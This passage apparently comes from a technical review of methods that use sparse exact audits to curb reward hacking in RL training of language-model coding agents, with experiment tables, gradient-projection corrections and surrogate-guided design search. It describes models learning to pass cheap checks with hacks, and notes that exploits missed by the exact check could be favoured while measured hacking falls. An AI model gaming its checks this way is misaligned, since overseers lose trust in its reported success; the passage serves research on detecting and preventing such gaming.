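Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, have a different aim. According to Li and colleagues, they estimate the training signal that a full audit would give, using stored attempts by coding agents and no training. Their method corrects advantages with the inverse-probability weights used for audit samples. Let $A_i$ be an answer's advantage without an audit and $A_i^{\text{full}}$ its advantage after one. If the auditor checks the group with probability $q$, and $Z$ is 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise, the corrected advantage is

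$$\hat A_i = A_i + \frac{Z}{q}\left(A_i^{\text{full}} - A_i\right) .$$

The average of $Z/q$ is 1, so $\hat A_i$ equals $A_i^{\text{full}}$ on average. At $q = 0.28$, each group the auditor checks gets 3.6 times the correction it needs, which makes up for the groups that get none.

Sakib and colleagues favour groups with more passes, to make the estimate less variable. A likely reason is that these groups are more likely to contain an error, so skipping one is more likely to leave something uncorrected. If each pass has a 25% chance of being a hack, a group with eight passes has a 90% chance of containing at least one. But checking that group takes eight audits, and training reinforces each of its hacks much less than it would reinforce a hack that was the only pass in its group. An auditor who wants to stop hacking with few checks should therefore start with the groups that have few passes,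 and may have to ignore those with many. An unbiased estimate, however, requires some chance of auditing every group that might contain a hack.

Li and colleagues tested both approaches in Countdown-Code. They also tested a version that weights single answers. There, a caught hack earns $1.2 - 2/0.28 = -5.94$, so that its average reward over audited and unaudited cases is the intended −0.8. Each method had three runs, except for unweighted random groups, which had one:

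| Audits | Hacks, last ten steps | Accuracy on new problems, relative to low-pass audits | Exact checks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | Under 1% | – | About 1,400 |
| Every passing answer | Under 2% | 2.2 points lower to 2.1 higher | About 5,000 |
| Random single answers, weighted | Under 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | About 1,300 |
| Random groups, weighted | 0.4% to 2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | About 1,400 |
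| Random groups, unweighted | 50.1% | 5.3 points lower | 2,368 |

Weighting lets random audits overcome the threshold of one half because it makes their average correction as strong as a full audit's. The weighted methods controlled hacking, but their models solved fewer new problems. A full audit applies the same average correction as the weighted random groups, yet its accuracy was close to that of low-pass audits, so the loss probably comes from the randomness of the corrections and the way the auditor distributes the checks. Li and colleagues could not identify which part of the randomness was responsible.

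Unfinished answers explain only some of the gap. With weighted single answers, the models reached the length limit on 3.3% to 13.9% of new problems. Low-pass audits still led by 4.5 to 5.9 points among the answers that a program could read. In one run with weighted groups, 23.4% of answers were unreadable, and the readable ones were more accurate than those from low-pass audits. Doubling the length limit for the 1,863 cut-off answers made only seven of them correct.

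Li and colleagues also tried the weighted group correction with audit probabilities that fall as the number of passes rises. In a single run, accuracy was 6.8 points higher than with equal probabilities and 1.2 points lower than with low-pass audits. They chose these probabilities to reduce the variance of the corrections, so the two aims need not always conflict. A small group may contain fewer errors, but it also takes fewer checks. However, they calculated the probabilities from 5,250 exact checks that are not included in the run's 1,498.

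In LeetCode, the weighted group correction did about as well as low-pass audits, apart from one run that ended with 3.4% hacks. Accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so LeetCode is a poor test of whether a method harms accuracy.

Better targeting could further reduce the number of checks. One rule in Countdown-Code used the true labels to pick the groups where an audit would change the advantages most. It matched low-pass audits on both hacking and accuracy with 648 checks instead of 1,403. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires the true labels before the audits, but a good predictor of hacks might achieve part of the reduction.

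### Predicting a run from its starting point

The theory behind low-pass audits concerns a single training step, so Li and colleagues tested whether the first step predicts the rest of a run. They took the starting model's answers to about 1,000 prompts, applied an audit rule to them and added up the advantages left on hacks. They predicted that hacks would make up less than 2% of answers by the last ten steps if the total was negative, and at least 10% if it was positive.

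The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs. Li and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance for 16 of the runs, and 13 of those predictions were right. The other three were near misses, with runs that ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%. But many of the 39 runs repeated the same few designs, and Li and colleagues did not compare their method with a simpler one, such as always predicting success for low-pass audits.

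Only the sign of the total was informative, not its size. A rule that audited parts of groups left a more negative total than low-pass audits throughout its run, yet ended with more hacking (48% of answers, compared with 31%). The prediction also takes many exact checks, because it requires knowing which passing answers are hacks. One Countdown-Code sample took 5,250 checks, almost four times as many as a whole run with low-pass audits. A developer might still find this worthwhile before a much longer run.

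### Correcting the update instead of the reward

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* leaves the cheap check's rewards unchanged and instead uses audits to correct the training update, as outlined earlier. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance rate and $\nabla p_{H}$ the gradient of the probability of the accepted errors that audits have found. The projected audit correction is

$$u = -\lambda\left(I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_{H} ,$$

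where $\lambda$ sets its strength and the bracket removes the part that would change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the correction makes errors less likely, it must make correct answers more likely by the same amount.

For example, suppose there are two parameters, with $g = (2, 0)$ and $\nabla p_H = (1, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, pushing directly against the errors moves the parameters along $(-1,-1)$. This lowers the probability of errors and the probability of acceptance at the same rate of 2, so the probability of correct answers doesn't change. The projected correction is $(0,-1)$, which lowers the probability of errors at a rate of 1, raises the probability of correct answers at the same rate and leaves acceptance unchanged.

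Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which the model can pass by copying a faulty hint. They audited each accepted answer with probability 100%, 50% or 25%. After 20 rounds, averaged over five runs, 97.2% of answers to test prompts were correct at the 100% audit rate and 95.2% at the 25% rate, compared with 2.2% without the correction. The 50% rate also increased correct answers and reduced errors.

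Auditing a quarter of the answers probably worked so well because the errors were alike. If copying the hint is the main way to cheat, making the audited copied answers less likely also makes the unaudited ones less likely. If there were several unrelated exploits, audits that found only one might do little to reduce the others.

An adapted version failed in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues found that the original correction ruined the model within one step, so they changed the projection to suit their optimiser. Hacking then rose to 64.8% of late answers, compared with 15.2% without the projection. The failure may lie in the adaptation, which the original method's guarantee does not cover, and each result comes from one run.

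A more general possible explanation is that hacking is the easiest way to raise acceptance. The push against hacks would then point almost directly against $g$, and the projection would remove most of it. The projection would therefore protect the hacks as well as progress on the learned check. Low-pass audits avoid this because they change the reward itself and allow acceptance to fall.

### Repairing a surrogate during a design search

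In the 200-round design searches by Feng and colleagues described earlier, a language-model agent proposes designs, and a surrogate guides the search by predicting their quality from a table of known examples. Each exact result is added to the table as a new row, which improves the surrogate without retraining.

The agent does not choose which design gets an exact evaluation. A separate rule picks one from the archive of all earlier proposals, usually the one with the highest expected improvement:

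$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(y - y_{\text{best}},\,0)\big] .$$

Here $y$ is the design's uncertain quality and $y_{\text{best}}$ is the best exact result so far. Suppose $y_{\text{best}}$ is 10. A design that will certainly score 10.5 has an expected improvement of 0.5. Another has a 20% chance of scoring 14 and otherwise scores 7.75. Its average is only 9, but its expected improvement is 0.8, so it gets the exact evaluation. The result will either confirm that the design is excellent or correct an overestimate that the agent might have pursued.

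Feng and colleagues measure regret, the shortfall from the best known design as a share of the range of outcomes:

| How the search uses exact evaluations | Number | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.3% |
| Before the search only, by expected improvement | 32 | 9.8% |
| During the search, to cover the design space | 32 | 11.7% |
| During the search, on the highest prediction | 32 | 9.8% |
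| During the search, by expected improvement | 32 | 5.5% |
| Every round, on the agent's own choice | 200 | 7.6% |
| Every round, by expected improvement | 200 | 2.8% |

Expected improvement did better with 32 evaluations than the agent's own choices did with 200, though the difference is uncertain with only 20 problems. Regret fell from 9.2% with 8 evaluations to 7.8% with 16 and 4.8% with 64, so each extra evaluation helped less on average. When the exact results were noisy, the method still beat evaluating everything before the search (9.1% against 11.2%).

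These problems may suit the surrogate unusually well, because Feng and colleagues generated them with a procedure inspired by the artificial data used to train such models. A Gaussian process, which is a different kind of surrogate, had a regret of 8.1% with the same rule and the same 32 evaluations.

In a further experiment, the exact results that most improved a surrogate's average accuracy were not the most useful to an optimiser. On 40 artificial problems, Feng and colleagues added 32 exact results to each of two surrogates, starting from 100 or 1,000 examples. Choosing the designs to check at random, or where predictions were most uncertain, improved average accuracy the most but reduced regret by only 5% and 6% of the range of outcomes. Three rules for choosing designs that the surrogate might rate highly reduced regret by 39% to 42% and left average accuracy almost unchanged.

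Regret depends on the few places where the surrogate predicts its highest values. Average accuracy covers the whole design space, and a random design seldom falls in one of those places. Thirty-two results are also few compared with 1,000 examples, so even the best gains in average accuracy were small. A developer who judged each batch of audits by how much it improved the check's average accuracy would therefore have chosen the wrong rule here.

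Feng and colleagues also searched for new materials in 30 chemical systems. The "exact" check was itself a learned model, which predicted a crystal's energy more accurately than the model guiding the search. They compared searches that used 32 exact evaluations over 300 rounds with searches that used one in every round. The searches that used one in every round needed 6.4 to 10.3 times as many exact evaluations to find the same number of stable materials.

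That saving leaves out some of the evaluations needed. The sparse searches proposed an average of 54 to 130 stable materials each, more than their 32 evaluations could confirm, so Feng and colleagues evaluated all the proposals afterwards. Anyone who wanted to know which proposals were stable would have to run those evaluations too. A fairer comparison uses the best material that each search had confirmed along the way, and by that measure the saving was 78% to 82%. Full feedback also found more materials by the end of its 300 evaluations.

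The choice of which designs to check also mattered in shorter searches, which had ten evaluations over 100 rounds. Checking the agent's current proposal every tenth round produced a best material that scored 78 on average, about the same as the 79 reached with a surrogate that was never updated. Choosing designs from the archive by expected improvement raised the average to 128.

### Scheduling exact evaluations in evolutionary search

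Engineers faced this problem long before language-model agents. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of designs, makes altered copies of the better ones and repeats this for many generations, which can take thousands of evaluations. In the early 2000s, Yaochu Jin and colleagues described two ways to combine a surrogate with exact evaluations. In generation-based control, the algorithm evaluates every design exactly in some generations and uses the surrogate in the others. In individual-based control, it evaluates some designs exactly in every generation, often those with the best predicted scores.

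With 50 designs per generation, 100 generations and 1,000 exact evaluations, the engineer could evaluate every fifth generation in full or ten designs in each generation. Under the first schedule, the population can drift towards the surrogate's errors for four generations in a row. The second catches errors sooner, but it compares exact scores with predicted ones, so a design with an inflated prediction can displace a better design with an exact score. Whole-group audits in language-model training avoid a similar problem because every passing answer in an audited group has an exact verdict.

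In 2025, Hanawa, Harada and Miura compared these schedules on standard test problems, using artificial surrogates whose accuracy they could set. They included a third method, pre-selection, which produces extra designs and evaluates exactly only those that the surrogate rates best. Individual-based control did best with inaccurate surrogates, generation-based control over a wide middle range, and pre-selection with very accurate ones. Pre-selection kept improving as accuracy rose, while the other two changed little beyond a certain level.

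A surrogate can become less accurate as the search moves away from the training data, so the best schedule for exact evaluations may change during a run. Jin and colleagues proposed adjusting the frequency of these evaluations based on the surrogate's recent errors.

### Longer runs, unknown exploits and imperfect exact checks

The language models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues usually trained for only 40 steps after hacking emerged. The relapse under the heavier penalty came late in such a run, so a method that seems to have worked by step 40 could still fail later. Li and colleagues also tracked hacks and correct answers during training, but could not tell from either figure that some methods were producing very long answers that never finished.

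Each training environment also had one main exploit, which the researchers knew in advance, so they could write an exact check that recognised it and start training from a model that already used it. In a real system, an exploit that appears in one answer in 1,000 would give the auditor far fewer examples to find. Low-pass audits should still be more likely to select those answers while the exploit is new, because an exploit that succeeds where most attempts fail produces groups with few passes. On easy problems, however, its passes would be mixed in with many correct ones.

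Finally, the experiments treat the exact check as reliable, and in LeetCode and Countdown-Code it takes so little computing that Li and colleagues could label every answer. If the exact check misses some exploits, audits penalise only the others, so training the policy to pass would favour the ones the check misses. More audits with the same check would strengthen this effect, and the measured share of hacked answers could fall to zero while the true share rose.
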